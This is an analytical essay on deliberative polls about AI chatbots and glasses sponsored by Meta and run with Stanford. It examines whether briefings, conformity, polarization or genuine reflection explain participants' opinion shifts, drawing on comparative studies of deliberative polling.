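The control group took no part in the event, so comparing the two groups can't show which part of it changed participants' answers. Participants in the 2023 chatbot forum received a 50-page information pack in advance, according to Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the forum. Over the weekend they watched videos, talked in small groups and listened to panels of six experts. They also had a reason to try a chatbot beforehand, and the project paid them for their time.

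The difference in differences therefore measures the effect of the whole package, not of discussion alone. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw some participants who kept their cameras off and never spoke, despite repeated prompts, so they only read, watched and listened.

An opinion someone formed by reading the briefing may be as good as one formed in conversation, provided the briefing was fair. If it was slanted, the discussion probably was too, since the groups worked through the briefing's arguments.

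### How a balanced briefing can steer

A briefing can give each side three arguments and still favor one side if that side's arguments are stronger. It can also leave out a tradeoff. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the glasses forum is about sharing data "in exchange for AI development leading to better products and services". A briefing with this wording would encourage people to ask whether the exchange is worth it, but not whether the products and services will improve.

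The choice of proposals matters too. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and Stanford jointly set the topics for the chatbot forum. In all three proposals about memory, the chatbot used past conversations. Participants could oppose all three, but there was no proposal they could support in which the chatbot starts afresh each time.

The page of the US report that lists the three proposals on what AI glasses may capture is a good example of how much a few lines can settle:

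- The glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to capture "without my involvement".
- The glasses work out what to capture but "interrupt my experience" to ask permission.
- The user controls the processing, and the glasses capture only on a specific instruction.

The proposals are ordered from the least user control to the most, so the first can make the others look moderate. The first two also include a drawback. The third doesn't, although having to direct every capture is a nuisance, and participants pointed out that it could be a serious one for disabled users.

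People in the small groups worried about bystanders who don't want to be recorded, but all three proposals are about the wearer and none gives bystanders a say. Someone who cared mostly about bystanders might have supported wearer control as the closest option. Meta therefore can't tell from the increase in US support for wearer control whether people think the wearer's permission is enough.

The proposals on who should decide how people use the glasses are uneven in a different way. The proposal about individuals includes a reassuring basis for the decision, "social norms and expectations", but those about companies, governments and the AI assistant do not.

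Participants saw the same proposals in both surveys, so the wording alone can't explain a shift. But the wording can affect what they learn from the event. When a briefing shows the same feature with and without a safeguard, participants learn to look for the safeguard. That may be why the option to delete chat history affected their ratings more after the event. This may also be a good reason to change a rating, if the safeguard deserves the attention.

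### Studies that separate information from discussion

Researchers have separated the effects of a deliberative event's parts by surveying the same people at several stages or by giving different people different parts.

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2002 poll in New Haven, Connecticut, that combined the two. The 133 participants discussed two local issues, expanding an airport and sharing property tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. All of them answered a survey after the first session. By then, everyone had received the briefing on both issues but had discussed only one, so a difference between the halves had to come from the session.

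Opinions on revenue sharing shifted dramatically among people who had discussed it and not at all among those who hadn't, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized trials. The effect on the airport issue was much weaker. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people had probably heard the airport arguments already. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation changes opinions more on less prominent issues. If they are right, discussing chatbot memory would have changed opinions more in 2023 than it would now.

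Each New Haven session included both small groups and a panel of experts and advocates, so the design separates the effect of the session from that of the briefing, but not the effect of the discussion from that of the experts. The design would be easy to copy. The 2023 chatbot forum spent one day on how chatbots give advice and the other on how they interact with people, so it could have done this by reversing the days for a random half of the groups and adding a short survey on Saturday evening.

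Studies that follow one group through successive stages tend to find a lot of change before any formal discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than while discussing it. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", meaning that people weigh arguments in their own heads. The jury had only 12 members, though. A Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro also found more change in the weeks when participants received the briefing than over the weekend of discussion, but it had no control group.

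The most detailed results come from a poll of EU citizens before the 2009 European elections. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) reports the answers of 348 participants at four points in time. The averages below are on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Recruitment | Arrival | End of event | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
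| Importance of immigration | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 |
| Climate action ahead of economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 |
| Importance of climate change | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 |

Between 53% and 63% of the opinion change measured by the end of the event had already happened when participants arrived. By then they had received briefing materials, but they had also been through several weeks of an election campaign. The control group wasn't interviewed on those dates, so nobody can subtract the campaign's effect. By August, the control group had moved 0.24 points toward climate action and less on the other three measures.

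Sanders also asked participants how useful they had found the briefing, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations. People who rated one of these more highly didn't consistently change their opinions more. He tested other explanations too, including gains in knowledge, and only four of about seventy effects were significant, roughly what chance would produce. This is weaker evidence against a briefing effect than it looks, because if a briefing moved everyone by half a point, people's ratings of its usefulness would be unrelated to how far they moved.

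In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the results by stage. Among participants who chose a side, 57.0% favored resuming before they received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. So the small net change came before the session. These percentages leave out undecided people, so they don't show how many made up their minds during the session, and switches in opposite directions could have canceled out.

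Studies with a separate information-only group, by contrast, suggest that briefing materials alone don't explain the shifts. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared about 100 people who attended a weekend event in Ireland with 101 who only received the same written materials on the economy. Opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40% among those who attended, and support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85%. Neither changed significantly in the information-only group. But the people in that group had said they couldn't attend, and the researchers had to assume that they read the materials.

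In the Irish results, opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% among those who attended. The two expert advocates at that session were there to set out both sides of the economic argument, but they agreed with each other about state assets. They also agreed about student fees, the only other question on which individual answers changed significantly more among participants than in the information-only group. Experts who disagree on the general issue may still agree on a particular proposal, so forums should report where the panelists stood on each one.

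The strongest comparison is from Tanzania, where people were assigned to groups at random. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, began with about 2,000 adults and showed 702 of them a half-hour video with arguments for and against various natural gas policies. They also invited 401 of the 702 to a two-day deliberative event, and 370 came. When interviewers phoned weeks later, people who had only seen the video held much the same policy opinions as the control group. Those also invited to the event had become more favorable to exporting gas and less favorable to cash payments to households, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison includes people who were invited but didn't come, so self-selection can't explain the difference.

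Opinions moved before the discussion in Europe but not after a video in Tanzania, perhaps because the Europeans knew they would soon have to discuss the issues with strangers. That gave them a good reason to read the briefing and try out arguments on friends. A half-hour video also contains much less than a pack of reading, and its effect may have faded by the time of the phone call. A change before the discussion therefore isn't necessarily an effect of the briefing alone, and the AI forums could resemble either the European or the Tanzanian case.

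### What a briefing-only group would reveal

A forum could find out by adding a third group that gets the briefing but doesn't attend. If ΔP, ΔB and ΔC are the changes in the averages of the participants, the briefing-only group and the controls, then

$$\text{effect of the briefing} = \Delta B - \Delta C$$

$$\text{what the event adds} = \Delta P - \Delta B$$

US participants' rating of the undisclosed use of past conversations fell by 0.97 points and the controls' fell by 0.37, so the effect was 0.60 points. If the rating in a briefing-only group had fallen by 0.80, then 0.43 points of the effect would come from the briefing and only 0.17 from the discussion and the experts. If it had fallen by 0.40, nearly all of the effect would come from the discussion and the experts.

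The organizers would have to assign people to the third group at random from those willing to attend, and pay them to read the materials. They could also survey some participants just before the first session, to see whether expecting a discussion affects their answers. With groups the size of those in 2023, the margin of error on each part would be about 0.4 points, so only a lopsided split would be clear in a single country.

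People may have drawn sensible conclusions from a fair briefing, so a large briefing effect wouldn't show that the briefing was biased. To test for bias, the organizers would have to vary the briefing, for example by having some groups read a version written by Meta's critics. If both versions led to similar final opinions, it would be much harder to argue that Meta's influence on the materials determined the result.

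Language models are not a substitute for the missing group. Jang and colleagues gave six models the profiles of real Shin-Kori respondents, followed by summaries of both sides. Support for resuming construction then fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, but rose in the real panel.

### The rise in favorable views of AI

The result that should worry a skeptic most isn't about any of the proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combines three questions, on whether AI has positive impacts on people's everyday life, work environment and personal life. The share who think it does rose in all ten country samples for which the lab gives figures:

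| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
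| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

(India's change differs from the gap between its two percentages because of rounding.)

If rises and falls were equally likely, ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. Something clearly pushed the answers upward, but it may not have been the discussion. The 2023 control comparison covers the proposals but not this measure, so people who did not take part may have shown some of the same rise. The lab also writes that the US share after deliberation was 9.7 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, but its table gives a difference of 7.2 points.

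Experience with the technology is a plausible cause of the rise in favorable views. Between the two surveys in 2023, the share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 12.3 points in Brazil, 7.3 in Germany, 9.4 in Spain and 11.8 in the United States. Favorable views rose by less than this in every country, so new users could account for the whole increase if enough of them found chatbots useful and came to say that AI has a positive impact on everyday life. But Brazil had the largest increase in use and the smallest in favorable views, so experience is probably not the only cause.

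Participants' opinions may also shift out of goodwill toward the host. The EU-wide poll of 2009 was about immigration and climate change, but it also made people feel more European. Participants' average rating of how European they felt rose from 7.11 to 7.53, while the controls' average rose from 6.76 to 6.83. The EU had funded the event and paid for participants to spend three days in a hotel near Brussels. Sanders thinks that meeting people from other countries in a friendly setting may have caused the increase. He also notes that an earlier EU-wide poll, on Turkey's entry into the union, produced no such increase, so being a guest doesn't reliably make people fonder of the host.

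Participants in 2023 became more positive overall, but their answers to more specific statements don't look like the result of a sales pitch. They seem to have learned about both benefits and risks. Chang and colleagues report that, across the four countries, agreement rose most with the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. It rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, the biggest gain was for a statement about privacy and data security. Participants also became less worried that students would lose the ability to think critically, and more inclined to agree that chatbots save companies time.

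The overall rise is useful to a company that sells AI, whatever caused it. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary for the advertising industry, concluded from the 2023 results that companies could benefit from ad campaigns that teach consumers about the technology. But the rise is a poor guide to what the public would think of AI after reflection, because the forums asked participants to consider how chatbots, agents and glasses should behave, not whether AI is good for them.

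### Safeguards and their limits

Meta was the first private company to start a deliberative poll about its own products, according to Democracy Technologies. The organizers can answer concerns about a sponsor's influence by pointing to the outside vetting of the briefings and the competing experts. Meta says Stanford releases the final reports, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab expects the independent researchers to publish papers on the results.

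These safeguards help, but they mostly protect the later stages. Independent researchers can recalculate every average and could find that a shift disappears when they subtract the change in the control group, but they can't recover answers to questions the poll didn't ask. Stanford's control of the report makes it harder for Meta to hide an unfavorable result, but it doesn't guarantee that results favorable to Meta are reported cautiously. The 2023 report lists the rise in favorable views among its four key takeaways without mentioning that this rise has no control comparison.

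It also isn't entirely clear who did what in the 2023 forum. Democracy Technologies writes that Stanford administered it, while the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, says it "designed and delivered" the forum with Meta as the sponsor. A report that named who drafted each part of the briefing and listed the reviewers' changes would be more informative than a general statement that a committee vetted it.

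The best evidence against sponsor bias is that several opinions moved in directions inconvenient for a technology company. Participants turned against using past conversations without telling the user, humanlike chatbots that don't disclose that they are AI, and glasses that determine automatically when to record. It is hard to see why a company would rig a briefing to get these results. The shifts don't rule out subtler influence, though, because a company could easily accept having to notify users, and might prefer that to a debate about whether it should keep their conversations at all.

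After the US forum on glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence opinions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. They may have been thinking of the videos or the lists of pros and cons. Because the question was about the platform, the figure may also leave out people who trusted the software but thought the briefing or the experts were slanted.

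## Checking for conformity and polarization in the small groups

Even with a fair briefing and a disinterested sponsor, participants can influence one another in ways that have little to do with reasons. Suppose someone hears seven people in a row say that chatbots must disclose what they remember. That person may move toward them because the arguments were good, because seven people seem unlikely to be wrong, or because it would be awkward to disagree. Critics of group discussion worry about three effects:

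| | How it works | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | People match what most of the group seems to think | Ratings within each group move closer together |
| Domination | People follow the most talkative or highest-status members | The group's average moves toward those members' first ratings |
| Group polarization | A group that leans one way talks itself further that way | Groups that start above the midpoint rise, and groups that start below it fall |

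Conformity and polarization can both widen the differences between groups. Two groups move apart if they polarize in opposite directions or if the members they each conform to hold opposite views.

### The case against group discussion

The best-known evidence on conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that people normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 36.8% of the time when everyone else in the room, all of them working with Asch, gave the same wrong answer. Errors fell by three-quarters when one other person gave the right answer, and they also fell sharply when people could answer in private.

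Some of Asch's subjects went along with the wrong answer to avoid standing out, while others concluded that their own eyes must be wrong. Both motives also exist in a discussion, even though Asch's subjects weren't exchanging reasons and it's hard to imagine a good argument for the wrong line. Private answers remove most of the first motive but not the second.

Conformity alone can't explain polarization, because people who conform move toward the group's average, and in a polarizing group the average itself moves. In early experiments by James Stoner, groups of management students discussed how much risk someone should take, for example by leaving a secure job for a new company. In twelve of thirteen groups, the joint decision was riskier than the members' typical first answer. When Stoner then asked for their private opinions, 39% had become more willing to take risks and 16% more cautious.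 Later experiments produced shifts toward caution on questions where people started out cautious.

Sunstein gives two explanations for polarization. One is that people like to see themselves as, say, slightly bolder than average, so they adjust when they learn how bold the others are. The other is that a group leaning one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, and its members find some of them persuasive. Both probably contribute, since people who only learned the others' positions shifted about half as much as people who discussed the issue.

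Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this on political questions with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In their working paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) also report that people within each group came to agree more, while the division between the two cities grew.

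### Why a deliberative poll should be different

A deliberative poll assigns people to groups at random, so a typical group contains both supporters and opponents of most proposals, unlike a group from Boulder, which has few conservatives. The briefing gives arguments for both sides, which matters if polarization comes from hearing mostly one side's arguments. Participants are also under less pressure to conform because they answer the final survey privately and the group doesn't reach a joint verdict.

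Sunstein accepts much of this. He notes that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize, which he attributes to the briefing materials. He also describes an experiment with groups of six, each made up of two opposed trios. Discussion moved people toward the center, most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as the death penalty.

Even in random groups, discussion can favor the side that is easier to argue. In a study of mock juries, Sunstein and his colleagues found that discussion raised the damages awarded against a company almost regardless of where the jurors started, apparently because it was easier to argue for a high award ("we need to send a powerful signal") than for a low one. Sunstein calls this rhetorical asymmetry, and it could easily affect a discussion of chatbots that secretly use old conversations, since "they should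 at least tell us" is easy to say and hard to answer in 45 seconds. Every group would then shift in the same direction, whichever way it first leaned. That may be the right direction, but the groups could also be moved by an argument that is easier to make and no better than the alternatives.

### Small groups in 21 earlier polls

Researchers, including the inventor of deliberative polling, have tested the organizers' reply by looking for all three effects in 21 earlier polls, 16 held in person and five online. The polls had 372 small groups, and the researchers counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601.

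They measured convergence by how much a group's standard deviation fell, and polarization by how far the group's average moved from the midpoint in the direction it already leaned. For domination, they checked whether the average moved toward the initial ratings of the group's men, better-educated members or richer members. The sizes below are converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Share of cases | Average size |
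|---|---|---|
| Ratings within the group moved closer together | 59.5% | 0.13 |
| The group's average moved further from the midpoint | 45.4% | −0.22 |
| The group's average moved toward its advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.15 to +0.08 |

With no tendency either way, each share would be about 50%. Groups converged a little more often than not, but slightly more moderated than polarized, and they moved away from their advantaged members slightly more often than toward them. People did still change their minds, with individual ratings moving by about 2 points on average in one direction or the other.

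These figures are good evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely do what the Colorado groups did. They may even overstate convergence, because ratings in Meta's control groups also moved closer together without any discussion. But regression to the mean could hide a little polarization, since a group average that falls back toward the midpoint counts as moderation.

The researchers also infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits, reasoning that social pressure would have produced larger effects. This inference is less secure, because the three effects could be just as small if everyone simply followed the briefing. The test for domination also covers only social categories, not individuals, so a group in which everyone followed one confident person would register as dominated only if that person's views resembled those of the other men, graduates or high earners.

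### Do the AI results look like polarization?

If a country leans toward a proposal, most of its randomly formed groups will lean that way too. If those groups polarize, the national average moves further from the midpoint. Most of the averages that changed significantly in 2023 moved in this way. Polarization could also have contributed to the largest American shifts on AI glasses, such as the rise in support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules.

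Polarization can't explain shifts against the original lean. Indian participants started slightly in favor of always-on glasses, with an average of 5.67, but the average fell by well over a point, to below the midpoint. If their first ratings had a variance of about 10, roughly three-quarters of randomly formed groups of ten would have started above the midpoint, so polarization would have pushed most groups up. The undisclosed use of past conversations is a weaker example, because the Brazilian, Spanish and American averages started only just above 5 before falling.

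To test for polarization properly, we'd need each group's average before and after the event. The lab has this information for all the AI forums but hasn't published it. With groups formed at random, we'd only need to check whether those that started higher on a proposal also gained more, after allowing for regression to the mean.

### Measuring whether people changed places

Goyal and colleagues check for conformity in a different way. They argue that if discussion only moves opinions closer together, the person who was most in favor at the start should still be most in favor at the end. If people reconsider, some will overtake others. They call this reordering opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped.

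If four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, their average rating is 5. The table shows three ways their opinions might change without changing that average.

| | First rating | Squeezed together | Reordered | Conforming in two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Four people form six pairs. In the squeezed version, all six pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. In the reordered version, Ana overtakes Ben and Chloe while the other four pairs keep their order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Both versions end with ratings of 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same final average and variance, but tau is lower when opinions mix more.

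In real surveys, many people give the same rating. Goyal and colleagues break these ties by adding a small random number to each person's ratings. Each person gets the same number in both surveys, so two people who are tied both times count as having kept their order.

In both 2022 and 2023, participants' ratings changed order more than the controls' did:

| | Participants' median tau | Controls' median tau | Questions on which participants' tau was lower |
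|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual reality | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023, chatbots | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

The 2022 forum was much larger, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, so its agreement with the 2023 result is valuable. The difference between participants and controls is very consistent but small. On a typical question, tau was lower among participants by 0.043 in 2022 and 0.053 in 2023, so only two or three more pairs in every hundred swapped places among participants than among controls.

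The consistency across 69 out of 71 questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people answered all of them. If participants answered the second survey a little more carelessly than the controls did, perhaps because they were tired after a weekend of meetings, their tau would be lower on nearly every question.

The results for the spread of opinion are more mixed. In 2022, participants' ratings became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions. The controls' ratings did so on only two, by less than 1% each time. In 2023, participants' ratings became more spread out on only four questions. So discussion sometimes increased disagreement, which we wouldn't expect if participants were all drifting toward a common view.

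### Why conformity can also mix opinions

Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that deliberation leads participants to reconsider their views and not just drift uniformly. The mixing is evidence against everyone drifting toward the same national average. But the researchers calculate tau across all participants, not within each small group, so it can miss conformity, which happens inside the groups.

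The last column of the made-up example shows the problem. Ana and Chloe are in one room, and Ben and Dev are in another. Nobody gives any reasons, and everyone adopts the average of their own room. Ben and Chloe swap places because Ben's room was more favorable than Chloe's. Three other pairs keep their order, and two are now tied. The random numbers put each tied pair in either order equally often, so tau averages (3 − 1)/6, or 0.33, the same as in the version where Ana changed her mind.

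An increase in spread doesn't rule out conformity either. With rooms of equal size,

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within rooms} + \text{variance of the room averages}$$

In the example, the total starts at 4 + 1 = 5. If everyone in one room had ended at 2 and everyone in the other at 8, the total would have been 0 + 9 = 9. Disagreement in the whole sample would have nearly doubled, even though everyone agreed with the others in their room.

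In a real forum, randomly formed groups of ten start with fairly similar averages, so if people only moved a little toward their own group's average, few would swap places with people in other groups. Conformity would cause noticeable mixing only if it pulled the groups in different directions, for example toward different confident speakers. I doubt that conformity explains all of the extra mixing, but we can't say how much it explains without results for each group.

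The pooled figures also combine countries. Ratings of how humanlike chatbots should be rose in Spain and fell in Germany, so a Spaniard and a German could swap places in the ranking just because their countries moved in opposite directions. Calculating tau separately for each small group, or at least for each country, would avoid this problem.

### What people said, and who moved

Goyal and colleagues also looked for what in the discussions predicted a change of opinion. The transcripts of the Meta forums didn't correspond cleanly to the survey questions, so they used *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event held with 38 US colleges and universities on the same platform. Its participants discussed topics such as abolishing the Electoral College, a wealth tax and cash grants of $1,000 a month, and eight survey questions matched the items on the agenda. The findings below concern American politics,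 not AI, and come from an event without a control group.

A language model scored 6,232 statements from 116 rooms in three ways:

- whether the speaker opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2)
- how far the speaker backed the point with examples or anecdotes, from 1 to 5
- how far the statement introduced new ideas, also from 1 to 5.

Four graduate students checked the first score on 40 statements. All four agreed on only 15, which shows how hard it can be to tell which side a remark is on. In 94% of comparisons with an individual student, the model was at least as close as the student to the other raters' average. Averaging over a whole discussion also removes some of the noise.

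Ratings rose more in rooms where the discussion was more supportive. When a room's average statement was one point more supportive, its average rating rose by 1.60 points more on the 0 to 10 scale, after adjusting for the room's starting opinion, the length of the discussion and differences between the proposals.

Part of that is almost inevitable, because people who had already warmed to a proposal after reading about it would say supportive things. So Goyal and colleagues looked separately at people who said nothing about the proposal, on average 28.4% of a room. Their ratings still rose by 1.19 points more. I find this the most convincing evidence of influence in the paper. Everyone had the same background materials, and because people were assigned to rooms at random, there's little reason the silent members of a room would have reacted to them as its speakers did. The silent members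 might still be unusual, for instance if people who disagree with the room tend to speak up and those who agree stay quiet.

But we'd expect this kind of influence from conformity as well as from persuasion. When a room is full of supportive statements, participants hear more arguments in favor and also see that most people are in favor.

The results on examples and anecdotes are more useful for checking conformity, because how well speakers backed up their views shouldn't matter if people were responding only to how many others held each view. When statements scored one point higher for examples and anecdotes, the effect of a supportive discussion rose from 1.60 to about 2.07 points (p = 0.021). Among the silent members it rose from 1.19 to about 2.10. New ideas made no clear difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out, especially for the silent members.

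Goyal and colleagues describe the score for examples and anecdotes as justification quality and conclude that well-reasoned arguments are more persuasive. That description is generous, because a vivid story about one person would score well and a careful argument without an example might not. The result suggests that people responded to what others said and not only to which side the speakers were on, but they could have been responding to good storytelling.

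Among these rooms, when discussions were equally supportive, those with a starting average one point higher also had a change about 0.46 points lower on average. This is the opposite of polarization, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Any polarization would also partly show up in how supportive the discussion was, so this comparison could miss some of it.

### Surveying people before they talk

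The AI forums lack a survey just before the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) included one in an experiment with 1,173 Americans, described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Participants read a short, neutral text about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. Each person then spent seven minutes answering questions from a chatbot designed to make them examine their view, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. They took a second survey, discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and then took a third survey.

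| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of a person's change from first survey to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Change during the discussion in the gap between the group's furthest-apart members | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

By the end, people's opinions had shifted by about the same amount in all three conditions, but for those who used the chatbot, more of the shift happened before they met anyone. Surveys taken only at the start and the end would not have shown this difference.

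The discussion then narrowed differences of opinion in every condition. They narrowed most in groups that had used the chatbot, but Li and colleagues tested each condition's narrowing against zero and not against the others, so the ranking is uncertain. Some narrowing might have happened without a discussion. Where they could, the researchers used the first survey to put at least one supporter and one opponent in each group, and groups whose members are chosen for their differing answers tend to look closer together later. Measuring from the second survey reduces this problem, but people may have repeated the answers they gave minutes earlier, which would leave some of this regression to the mean for the third survey.

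The chatbot groups may have converged because of better arguments or because of conformity. A language model rated their discussions as better than those after the video, with 61.8% of the groups scoring above the median video group, and better arguments could have brought people closer together. But before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents than those who had written alone, and people who feel warmly toward each other may move toward each other's views out of courtesy. The amount of convergence is also not a good guide to how much the discussion affected people, because those who had watched the video changed their ratings more during the discussion than the chatbot users did (0.70 against 0.55), yet their groups converged less.

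### Telling persuasion from conformity

Suppose six members of a group support a proposal and four oppose it before the discussion, and nine support it afterwards. The three who switched may have heard a good argument they hadn't considered, or they may have noticed that they were outnumbered. The ratings would be identical either way. A lack of convergence is just as ambiguous, because it can follow a good discussion that revealed a real conflict of values or a bad one that changed nobody's mind.

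An experiment could separate the two by varying what people learn about one another. After the briefing, a forum could assign participants at random to one of these conditions:

- They see how the members of a group rated the proposal, but none of their arguments.
- They read the arguments from a group's discussion, with nothing to show how many people supported each side.
- They take part in an ordinary discussion.

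Conformity would be the better explanation if seeing the ratings alone produced most of the shift, and persuasion would be if the arguments alone did. In the risk-taking experiments, which had something like a ratings-only condition, learning other people's positions accounted for about half of the shift. Nobody has published such a comparison for the AI forums.

A cheaper test would use discussions that are happening anyway, if the survey questions match the agenda closely enough for researchers to link them to the transcripts. The informative groups would be those where the minority argues better than the majority, because people who conform should move toward the majority and people who respond to reasons should move toward the minority. Raters would have to judge the arguments without knowing how the group's opinions changed, and by a stricter standard than whether an argument includes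 an anecdote.

Random assignment helps with this too, because chance determines whose opinions each person hears. Researchers could build on the work of Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), who developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomized experiment in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*. But they would need to treat latecomers separately. The platform fills its rooms in order of arrival, so latecomers can end up in the same rooms, as Gelauff and colleagues point out. If latecomers also tend to think alike, their similar answers could be mistaken for influence.

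## Checking for signs of reflective judgment

Reflective judgment may explain whatever part of a shift remains after accounting for time, don't-knows, regression to the mean, the briefing and conformity, but so may other causes, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, participants may have learned to read survey questions more carefully. The size of the shift can't distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues, whose chatbot made people examine their own views, point out that a change after such an exercise could come from weighing different perspectives or from steering by the AI.

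We can't observe people weighing reasons, but we can look for things that usually go with it:

| Sign | What we would expect | How it could appear without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Participants understand the subject better, and this affects their ratings | They remember definitions from the briefing |
| Discrimination | Ratings depend more on details that matter | They learn one rule and apply it everywhere |
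| Coherence | Preferences fit together, and fit the person's reasons | The briefing supplies a ready-made way to arrange the options |
| Reasons | Participants can explain their ratings and answer the other side | They repeat arguments that had no influence on them |
| Durability | The new opinion lasts for months | They remember their last answer |

Someone who just copied the briefing could show one or two of these signs, but it would be hard to show all five without having thought about the subject.

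### What participants learned

Chang and colleagues report the results of five knowledge questions in the 2023 chatbot forum. The last row below adds up the percentages to give the average number of correct answers.

| Change in correct answers, in points | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | +5.4 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +6.9 |
| Challenges of using them | +3.2 | +12.6 | +13.2 | +12.2 |
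| How they work | −1.7 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.8 |
| What a "hallucination" is | +7.4 | +20.5 | +16.4 | +15.6 |
| What data language models train on | +4.4 | +13.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Average number correct out of five | 1.5 → 1.7 | 1.8 → 2.4 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 |

Participants learned something, but after the event the average participant still got no more than about half the questions right, even though the briefing materials contained all the answers.

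On questions with a single correct answer, scores rose as "don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly acquiring new knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs. Participants may instead have become more willing to guess, and with four options, a quarter of guesses would be right by luck. Guessing can't explain the German gain on hallucinations, because 82% of participants would have had to switch to it from "don't know", and only 60.5% had failed to answer correctly the first time. In Brazil, guessing could explain the gain if 30% had switched. The lab could settle this by publishing the share of wrong answers, which should fall if people learned and rise if they guessed.

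It also hasn't published the control group's knowledge scores. Some people probably looked up the answers after the first survey.

Results from the US forum on AI glasses were similarly mixed. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the share of participants who could describe "frontier AI" (the most advanced models) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who could define a hallucination rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. Correct answers rose less on how AI models learn (40.0% to 47.2%) and did not change significantly on what data language models use (12.0% to 13.4%). The lab concludes that deliberation made definitions clearer but didn't necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. CDDRL also reports that technical points remained difficult for participants in the 2024 forum on agents.

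People can judge whether glasses should record strangers without knowing how a model learns. It would help them more to know who can watch the recordings, how long the company keeps them and whether deleting a chat removes every copy, but none of the knowledge questions in either forum covered these things. The scores are therefore decent evidence that participants learned part of the briefing, but weak evidence that they understood what was at stake in the proposals.

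### Whether learning explains the changes

If knowledge drove the shifts, people who learned more should have responded differently from people who learned little. The lab hasn't published that comparison for the AI forums, and the country results don't support the idea. In 2023, Brazilians learned the least, but after subtracting the control group's change, they changed their opinions the most on the undisclosed use of past conversations, while Germans learned the most and changed theirs the least. But four countries are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the knowledge questions had little to do with that proposal.

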